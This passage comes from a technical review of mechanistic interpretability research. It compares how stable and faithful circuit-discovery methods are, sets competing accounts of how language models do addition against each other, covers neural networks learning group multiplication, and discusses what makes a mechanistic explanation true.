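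Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On a task about naming a later year, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The circuits shared three edges, giving an index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36, so it is informative about overlap only when the circuits are similar in size.

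Low overlap between circuits can suggest that a task has several good explanations only if the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. The same model's seven IOI circuits failed this test. They had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from true ambiguity. More prompts reduce sampling noise, but would not help if several circuits fit the data equally well.

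### Comparing circuits by what they do

Two circuits can share few edges and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task, in which a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

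Overlap alone suggested that rare and common words use slightly different circuits. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though the Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of a band's edges appeared in all three runs.

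In the functional tests, however, edges found in only one condition also helped on the others. When the researchers added these edges to the core shared by all five conditions, they improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the condition they came from. Circuits also worked about equally well on new samples from the same band.

The results depend strongly on how one defines the shared core. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

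Interchangeable edges, like the two inputs to an OR gate, could explain the difference. Suppose each search keeps one of two such edges at random. After five searches, one of the edges has appeared at least three times, so a majority rule keeps it. A rule requiring unanimity usually deletes both, because the chance that the same edge appears in all five searches is 1 in 16.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between bands, and in models above 70 million parameters the answer changed to match the swapped-in stream at least 94 per cent of the time. This result is weaker evidence than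 it looks, because in most of the models the swap worked best near the last layer, where the stream may already contain the answer whichever mechanism produced it.

Failing to find two mechanisms is weak evidence against them unless the same tests can detect two when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six models, removing the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying but not recall, and removing the MLP blocks in those same layers did the reverse. They then applied the whole procedure to these six models.

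| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, different word frequencies | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81 to 97% |
| Control models, copying and recall | 0.21 | −6% |

The procedure can evidently detect a clean split between two mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler split in a large pretrained model. A smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, although in one of the five models, circuits did slightly better when tested on their own band.

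### Searching for rival circuits

Repeated searches may keep finding similar circuits because nothing penalizes overlap. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

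Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 such searches. An edge that each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in all 20, so the low count doesn't necessarily conflict with the shared core in the Pythia models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique circuit and that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally. The evidence that they are all active is weaker. The method trains an on-off switch for each edge so that the remaining edges perform the task when all others are set to zero. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93 per cent of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 per cent. Either the second circuit doesn't work alongside the rest of the model, or it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first.

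Their smallest circuit has only three edges, running from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues classify head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With its query and key inputs removed, the head probably attends equally to every position. In a prompt where "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, it would then lower "John" more and leave "Mary", the correct answer, ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut in which the head plays a different role than it does in the full model.

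A stricter score allows fewer such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches. When the method scored circuits on how well they matched the model's full output distribution, the lowest Jaccard index between any two IOI circuits was 0.34, compared with 0.06 when it scored them only on choosing the right name.

### Random sets and untrained models

For each of their 75 circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues drew 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This minimum check is useful but easy to pass, because the random edges did not have to connect. Circuits in the largest model contained about 2.8 per cent of its edges, and a random set of that size includes all three edges of a given three-edge path only about once in 45,000 draws. A harder baseline would use connected sets with the same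 number of edges in each layer and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges tests the choice of edges. To test the search itself, the analyst resets the model's weights to random values and runs the same search with the same score. An untrained model cannot do the task, so if the search still finds a circuit that scores well, the score must come from the procedure. Researchers call such false positives "dead salmon" artefacts, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

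This check matters most for methods that train switches, because choosing which of 32,000 edges to keep is a form of learning and might assemble a solution from random parts. The three-edge IOI circuit would be better evidence about GPT-2's training if the same search failed on random weights. Task accuracy is a better score for this check than faithfulness, which means little when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

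### One circuit that merges several mechanisms

Stable results can hide the opposite mistake. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition, and the other was recalling which object is in a given box. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

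| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Most of the mixed circuit just combines the two separate circuits, although it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

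This happens because the search averages each edge's score over all prompts. Suppose edge P has an effect of 1.0 on addition prompts and none on box prompts, edge Q has the reverse, and edge R has an effect of 0.3 on both. In an even mixture, P and Q average 0.5 and R averages 0.3, so a search that keeps two edges will choose P and Q, although no prompt uses both. If only a tenth of the prompts involve addition, P averages 0.1 and the search keeps R instead, so the circuit loses the edge with the largest effect on addition.

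What researchers treat as one task may also contain a mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, with changes such as adding a third person to the IOI sentences, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit transferred to the other in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

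Some of these failures may come from noisy searches. The researchers allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but this doesn't show how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search on new prompts of the same variant. Extracting three circuits per variant, as in the Pythia study, would help to separate search noise from real differences between variants.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching. They record which edges matter on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each cluster. When they mixed different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. Among the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the clusters' circuits clearly separated the variants in four, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random groups, so for now it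 is most useful for finding large differences.

### What a certificate covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use repeated sampling to obtain a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run any search method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep the parts that appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs. Parts absent from more than that fraction are certified as outside the circuit, and the rest are undecided and also left out.

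The certificate covers r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Editing one example can affect only the 40 per cent of runs that keep it, so a part chosen in more than 95 per cent of runs would still appear in more than 55 per cent. Two edits could affect 64 per cent of runs, which might leave the part in a minority. Raising p to 0.99 increases r to 59, but each search uses only about 1 per cent of the examples, so the dataset has to be large.

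This calculation guarantees only that a part keeps its majority after such edits, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit itself as unchanged. Suppose the search selects a part whenever a run keeps at least one of six particular examples. With p = 0.6, this happens in 95.3 per cent of runs, so the part is in the certified circuit. Deleting one of the six examples lowers the figure to 92.2 per cent, and the part then counts as undecided despite its large majority.

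Leaving out undecided parts made the circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58 per cent fewer edges than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both were 100 per cent accurate.

The certificate covers only changes to the data. The model, units, replacement activation and search method stay fixed, so if the search makes the same mistake on every sample, that mistake will be certified too. The certificate also doesn't rule out a different circuit that performs equally well.

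### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Researchers often assign a role to a head in a circuit, such as "selects addition". This suggests that copying the head's output into the model's run on another prompt should transfer the request for addition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

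One example comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which had to add and subtract clock times. Five heads passed the usual tests:

- **Necessary.** Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which makes it about 6.5 times less probable. Other kinds of task lost at most 0.486.
- **Decodable.** A simple classifier could read information about the task from their outputs.
- **Reversible.** Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it.

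Quirke then moved the leading head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209. In a control, output from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

No head passed all four tests, though Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type. The method may also miss some real signals. Transferring a known task signal raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but failed when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The results therefore don't rule out a head that carries a portable instruction, but passing the first three tests doesn't show that a head carries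 one.

### Why some agreement counts for less

If a result holds across different prompts, methods and units, none of those choices alone can explain it, but it can still depend on something that stayed the same. For example, three gradient methods that all use noising can miss the same two interchangeable heads, so their agreement is not evidence that those heads are unimportant. Similarly, agreement between a gradient estimate and exact patching is evidence that the estimate is accurate, but not that the experiment measures the right thing.

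Méloux and colleagues point out that methods for finding sparse circuits generally score parts on individual prompts, combine the scores over a dataset and then apply a cut-off, so changing only the scoring method leaves the other two steps in place. Rai and colleagues found merged circuits with all three attribution methods they tried, so agreement between those methods would not have revealed that the circuits were merged.

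The Pythia study is a more convincing case of agreement. ACDC and EAP-IG selected quite different edges, with Jaccard indices of 0.28 to 0.60, but neither method found circuits with a large advantage on their own frequency band. However, the study kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, both methods could miss the difference.

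The most informative repeat therefore changes the assumption the analyst doubts most. An analyst worried about averaging can split the prompts, and one worried about interchangeable heads can add denoising. An analyst who doubts the choice of units can't compare circuits by edge overlap, because a circuit of heads and a circuit of learned features share no edges. The analyst can instead use each circuit to predict how the same new intervention will change the output, then check both predictions in the original model.

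## Two behaviours explained differently under different breakdowns

Comparing several teams' explanations of the same behaviour is one way to see how accounts built on different units relate. Two such behaviours are addition in language models and multiplication in small networks trained on mathematical groups.

### Adding with neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explained models' arithmetic in terms of individual MLP neurons. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B and repeated the study on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J 6B. The prompts were calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 that each fit in one token.

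Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks produce the answer. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six heads and the MLP blocks had a faithfulness of 0.97 under mean ablation. A linear classifier could read the answer accurately only at the last position from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for important neurons there. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent of them, was enough for high faithfulness.

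Most of these neurons fire for a simple pattern, such as a range of results, a particular last digit or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics and matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one.

For 36 + 59, a neuron for results from 90 to 100 raises the logits of those eleven answers, and a neuron for results ending in 5 raises the logits of answers ending in 5. Only 95 is in both sets, so the two neurons together favour the right answer, although neither identifies it alone.

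To test this account, the researchers set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95 per cent, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. They attribute the limited damage partly to other heuristics that still support the right answer.

### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used directions in the residual stream as their units. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine functions: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into what they call a helix.

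Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each circle:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The linear term can separate 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched the helix's fitted values for the correct first number into a run with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and patching in a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

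In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. They suspect that the blocks use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that step.

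### Adding with transcoder features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to Ameisen and colleagues' paper, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP blocks. Its attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that finds the last digit. On the second route, a feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a lookup table.

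| | Neurons | Periodic directions | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Site | MLP neurons at the last position | Residual stream at the numbers and the last position | MLP outputs, with attention patterns fixed |
| Main evidence | Removing the neurons for a pattern | Patching in a fitted helix | Attribution graph |
| How 95 arises | Many patterns each add to its logit | Angles add up on four circles | A rough size and a last digit combine |

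### Where the addition accounts agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of unit. A neuron that fires only for sums ending in 5 can get this pattern from the helix's circle with period 10. Suppose its input is cos(36° × (s − 5)), where s is the sum. The input is 1 if s ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only for those sums ending in 5. A threshold on the circle with period 100 picks out a range of sums in the same way. In both cases, the helix describes the neuron's input and the heuristic describes when it fires.

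Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence for this translation in GPT-J. They fitted periodic formulas to the inputs of its 4,587 most important neurons. With all other neurons set to their averages, the fitted inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real inputs.

Each method is also biased towards certain explanations. A transcoder's sparsity penalty would favour lookup features even if the model stored numbers on a helix. This is because most of a number's nine helix coordinates are nonzero, whereas a lookup feature for the last digits 6 and 9 is active for at most two of the 100 possible pairs. A helix fit with four periods chosen in advance could not have returned a lookup table.

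The accounts do conflict over whether the model first builds a single representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model uses many separate rules and no single algorithm, while the Clock algorithm applies the same operation to every pair of numbers. In GPT-J, the evidence favours an intermediate sum. Neurons in blocks 14 to 18 mostly depend on the two numbers separately, and later neurons mostly depend on their sum. Replacing the whole activation at the last position with the fitted helix for the sum also preserved much of the effect of patching. Removing heuristic neurons can't distinguish the two accounts, because the damage would be similar whether those neurons took the sum or the two numbers as input.

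GPT-J's mistakes fit either account. When it gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 about 74 per cent of the time, so the last digit is right but the rough size is wrong. Either a poorly read helix or heuristics for the wrong range could cause this error.

Other differences may reflect different experiments. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of sums correctly in the helix study but 23 per cent in the neuron study, which used numbers up to 300 and a shorter prompt. Both teams patched only prompts that the model got right, so they examined different sets of sums even in the same model. GPT-J also appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether its lookup features read from a helix.

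The same caution applies to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which attributes the answer's approximate size mainly to MLP layers and properties such as whether it is odd or even mainly to attention layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP blocks did most of the computation. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the Fourier features study used models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so both findings could be right.

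The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the fitted helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLP blocks, which multiply two sets of inputs together, allow a different method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has since brought the neuron and helix accounts closer together by finding that addition neurons in a Llama model can be grouped by period. Changing periodic directions learned from addition also changed the model's answers on other tasks about cyclic concepts. Periodic directions therefore matter in Llama too, although this doesn't show that it adds by rotation.

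### Two accounts of group multiplication

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The digits 0 to 9 form one if we add them and keep only the last digit. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network must output their product xy, the result of doing y and then x. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

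They proposed that the network converts each rearrangement to a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The matrices come from an irreducible representation, or irrep, which is a set of matrices, one for each element, that multiply in the same way as the elements and cannot be split into smaller blocks. For last digits, rotating by 36 degrees per unit is an irrep, so the period-10 step of the Clock algorithm is an example of this. To score a candidate answer z, the network multiplies the matrix for xy by the inverse of the matrix for z and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is largest when z is the right product.

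In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons detect whether the product belongs to a particular coset, a set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with the same element. For example, all rearrangements that send object 1 to place 2 form a coset.

Three objects are enough to see how this works. Let y swap 2 and 3, and let x swap 1 and 2. Doing y and then x sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Now give the numbers 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2, and use one neuron for each question of the form "does the product send i to j?" Its input is

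(value of the number that x sends to j) − (value of the number that y sends i to)

If the two numbers are the same, the product sends i to j and the input is zero. These are the inputs for all nine neurons:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product sends 1 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| The product sends 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The product sends 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The zeros give the right product. ReLU also turns negative inputs into zeros, so an inactive neuron is ambiguous, but an active one always rules out a mapping. Here the three active neurons rule out sending 2 to 1, 2 to 2 or 3 to 2. Only one of the six rearrangements remains, and it is the correct one.

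### Why the first tests could not decide

Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two irreps explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in their main network's logits. The coset account predicts almost the same pattern, because the trace of the larger irrep is one less than the number of objects that the candidate answer and the correct product send to the same place. Stander and colleagues therefore argue that the network counts shared cosets and its logits only look as if it had multiplied matrices.

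Their own evidence came from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects. More than 99 per cent of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. In the S5 networks, swapping the embeddings of x and y cut accuracy to about 1 per cent, and reversing the sign of only one embedding cut it to zero. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100 per cent, as the account predicts, because two equal values still cancel.

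In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues also identified gaps in each account. The matrix account does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account allows many different neuron inputs that cancel at the right time, including some that would also nearly cancel at the wrong time. It also explains little about the output weights and nothing about the bias.

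### One description that covers both

We can picture their solution for three objects by placing the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement corresponds to a 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle onto itself. Measuring the corners' positions along a suitable fixed direction gives the values 2, 0 and −2 used above, up to scale.

A neuron that uses these values fits both accounts. Its input from x or y depends only on where one corner goes, so that input is constant on cosets. The input is also a weighted sum of the entries of an irrep's matrix, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has both properties exactly when it has this form.

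Their account also specifies the output weights. In the example, an active neuron subtracts its activation from the candidates that send i to j and adds half of it to the others. This gives the scores in the last column:

| Candidate | Trace | Objects sent to the right place | Score from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| No change | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
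| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

All three columns identify the right product, but only the last distinguishes between the swaps. Researchers can check this more detailed prediction against a real network's logits.

The formula also narrows the dispute over matrix multiplication. Adding up the neurons gives the matrix for x, times a fixed matrix, times the matrix for y, so the whole layer does something close to matrix multiplication, although no single neuron does. This may be why Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product's matrix from the activations, while Stander and colleagues found no sign of the multiplication except when each matrix is 1 or −1.

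Wu and colleagues could also explain the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one irrep of S5 much more often than another, even though both use 4×4 matrices. The more common one needs only 5 corners, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

### Using a proof to test an explanation

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). It turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program cannot take any part of it on trust. It works in four steps:

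1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the winning margin is larger than the possible difference.

Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0 in the idealised network. If the real network can narrow this lead by at most 1.2, its answer must also be right. If it could narrow the lead by 3.5, the program cannot count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right. Mean ablation replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with an average, but a proof has to use the worst possible value, which the 2024 paper calls "pessimal ablation".

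Running S5 networks on all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives their exact accuracy without any understanding of how they work. An explanation is useful if it gives a similar guarantee with less computation. In the triangle account, the right answer wins by the same margin on every pair, so one forward pass of the idealised network is enough for step 2. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the two aims conflict, because a shorter proof usually gives a looser guarantee.

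Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and got these results:

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Account by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about half. Many of the networks where the proof failed work differently. In some, the neurons do not all measure the corners along the same direction, and in others, some pairs of corners have no neuron. Excluding these two kinds raised the mean guarantee to 91.7 per cent. The failed proofs revealed gaps that the earlier tests had missed, since all 100 networks show the patterns that both Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues described.

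A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, but a guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The guarantee depends on how researchers turn an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues accept that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. The coset patterns are real, but they leave too much unspecified to guarantee the right answer.

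Two papers from 2026 extend the representation account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* studies how training produces irreps for any finite group. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how the random starting weights of a network trained on modular addition determine which periods it learns. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still can't tell which irreps a network will use until they have trained it. Two networks can therefore use different irreps and still follow the same general method.

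### Telling descriptions from rival claims

Before treating two accounts as rivals, an analyst should check that they cover the same model, prompts and part of the forward pass, and then try to write each account's units in terms of the other's. If that works completely, both accounts predict the same result for every intervention, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. In the group networks, it worked only after Wu and colleagues added details that both accounts lacked.

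Any difference that remains after restating one account in the other's terms may be a real disagreement, and an experiment can test it if the accounts predict different results. For addition, the remaining question is whether late neurons use a stored sum or the two numbers being added. One could run GPT-J on 36 + 59 and, at the last position after block 18, change the helix for the sum from 95 to 85 while leaving those for 36 and 59 alone. The answer should change to 85 if later neurons use the stored sum, but stay at 95 if they use the two numbers. The experiment would be informative only if the directions that carry the sum can be changed without altering those that carry the two numbers.

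## What it could mean for a mechanism to be the true one

If someone ran that experiment on GPT-J and the answer changed to 85, that would be good evidence that late neurons use a stored sum. Researchers could still disagree about whether "the model adds by rotating a helix" is the true account or one of several good ones, because they disagree about what makes an account of a mechanism true.

### Looking for a privileged division

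Some researchers think a trained network has real parts that a good enough method would find. Parameter decomposition has the most explicit criteria for such parts. They should be simple, only a few should be needed on any one input, and ablating the others should barely change the network's output.

The best argument for this view is that two networks with different structures can behave identically. If one network stores colour and shape separately and another stores each coloured shape as a unit, damaging a single part might impair the first network on every blue object but the second only on blue squares. A division that matches the network's structure should predict the effects of untested changes.

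One way to choose between divisions is by description length, which is the number of bits needed to store the parts and to state which of them each input uses. In the earlier network with three colours and three shapes, if all nine combinations are equally common, specifying one of the three colours or one of the three shapes takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

| Dictionary | Directions to store | Bits to state which are active |
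|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 × 1.585 = 3.17 |
| Combinations | 9 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |
| One per picture, for 900 pictures | 900 | log₂ 900 = 9.81 |

An SAE's sparsity penalty favoured the nine combinations, but description length favours the six individual colours and shapes, because describing an object with them takes no more bits and there are fewer features to store. It also rules out the dictionary with one feature per data point.

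However, the shortest description of the data may not match how the network works. If the data contained only blue squares, red circles and green triangles, three directions would be enough to describe it, even if the network handled colour and shape separately. Showing the network a blue circle could reveal the difference. A circuit with few edges can also be a shortcut rather than the network's usual mechanism, as the three-edge IOI circuit probably is, which is a reason to require robustness to ablation as well.

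Description length also depends on the language of the description. If the only building blocks are rank-one matrices, the 2×2 identity matrix needs two of them, and the axis and diagonal divisions are equally short. If "return the input unchanged" is a building block, the matrix has only one part. The shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can reverse a ranking of short ones.

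Cammarata thinks the privileged parts are the network's own neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found an image-recognition circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this for superposition. He now thinks they were wrong, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination. This suggests counting a part as real if later parts use it, a criterion that depends less on the language of description. He also reports that ordinary architectural improvements to InceptionV1, an early image model, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99 per cent, with the same model size and training data. Shone and Dunlap found that a language model neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which also supports treating neurons as the privileged parts. But a neuron can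 be easy to interpret without being the right unit for a mechanism that involves many neurons.

Another possibility is to look for parts that training selects together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) suggests this in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, but describes the proposal as incomplete. The essay argues that the field lacks a clear account of what computation in a network consists of, and that the main problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins.

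All these criteria rank candidate divisions without showing that a good one exists. An optimiser returns the best decomposition it can find whether or not the network has separate mechanisms, so calling the result "the model's mechanisms" assumes that real networks contain them. Poor results could count against that assumption. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a long enough search still found damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts. That could mean the method needs work, or that the model doesn't divide neatly into separate mechanisms.

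### The strong feature hypothesis

Considerable evidence indicates that networks represent many properties of their input as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, holding that a network's whole computation consists of such features interacting and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand. A plan to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe depends on something like this stronger claim.

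Finding more understandable features doesn't establish that a network computes with them, because methods that search for understandable directions will tend to return them. There are also reasons to doubt that it does. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, which is a real variable but may not correspond to anything in the input or output. A researcher who labels units by the text that activates them could easily miss it. A network can also follow a rule without representing it. A chess network might move knights correctly because of many small tendencies, none of which represents the rule about knights.

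Even a correct label can leave the mechanism unexplained. Finding an "Arabic" feature shows that the model represents the language, but not whether it recognises the language by its alphabet or its grammar. It is also unclear which concepts are simple enough to count as one feature. "Dog" could be a single feature, or a combination of features for greyhounds, poodles and other breeds.

Defenders of a privileged division can accept much of this. Parameter decomposition doesn't require its parts to have meanings a person would recognise, so it could in principle find the part that advances a counter. The chess example is harder for them to answer, because if thousands of small tendencies produce the knight's moves, the shortest faithful description of that ability may be nearly as long as a list of the relevant weights.

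### Mechanisms at several levels

A programmer can describe a running program by its source code or by its machine instructions, and both descriptions can be right. Many researchers think of networks in the same way, and on this view, asking for the mechanism makes sense only at a stated level of description. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. A high-level algorithm accurately describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

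The usual test is an interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues, the developers of DAS, carry out like this:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and the part of the network that supposedly holds it.
2. Run the algorithm on a base input, but give the variable the value it takes on a second input, called the source.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the chosen part the activation it has on the source.
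4. Compare the two outputs.

The part of this procedure performed on the network is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds a prediction of exactly what the patched network should output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which that prediction is correct.

One task used with this test has four items as input. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. On A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". One algorithm for the task first works out whether the first pair matches and stores the result. Another just stores the first item and does everything else in a single later step. With A, A, B, C as the base, they predict different outputs:

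| Source | If the part stores whether the first pair matches | If the part stores the first item |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C | Yes | No |
| D, D, E, E | No | Yes |

With the source in the top row, the patched part would indicate that the first pair doesn't match. The second pair, B and C, doesn't match either, so the answer would become "yes". If the part stored only the first item, the patch would replace A with A and change nothing.

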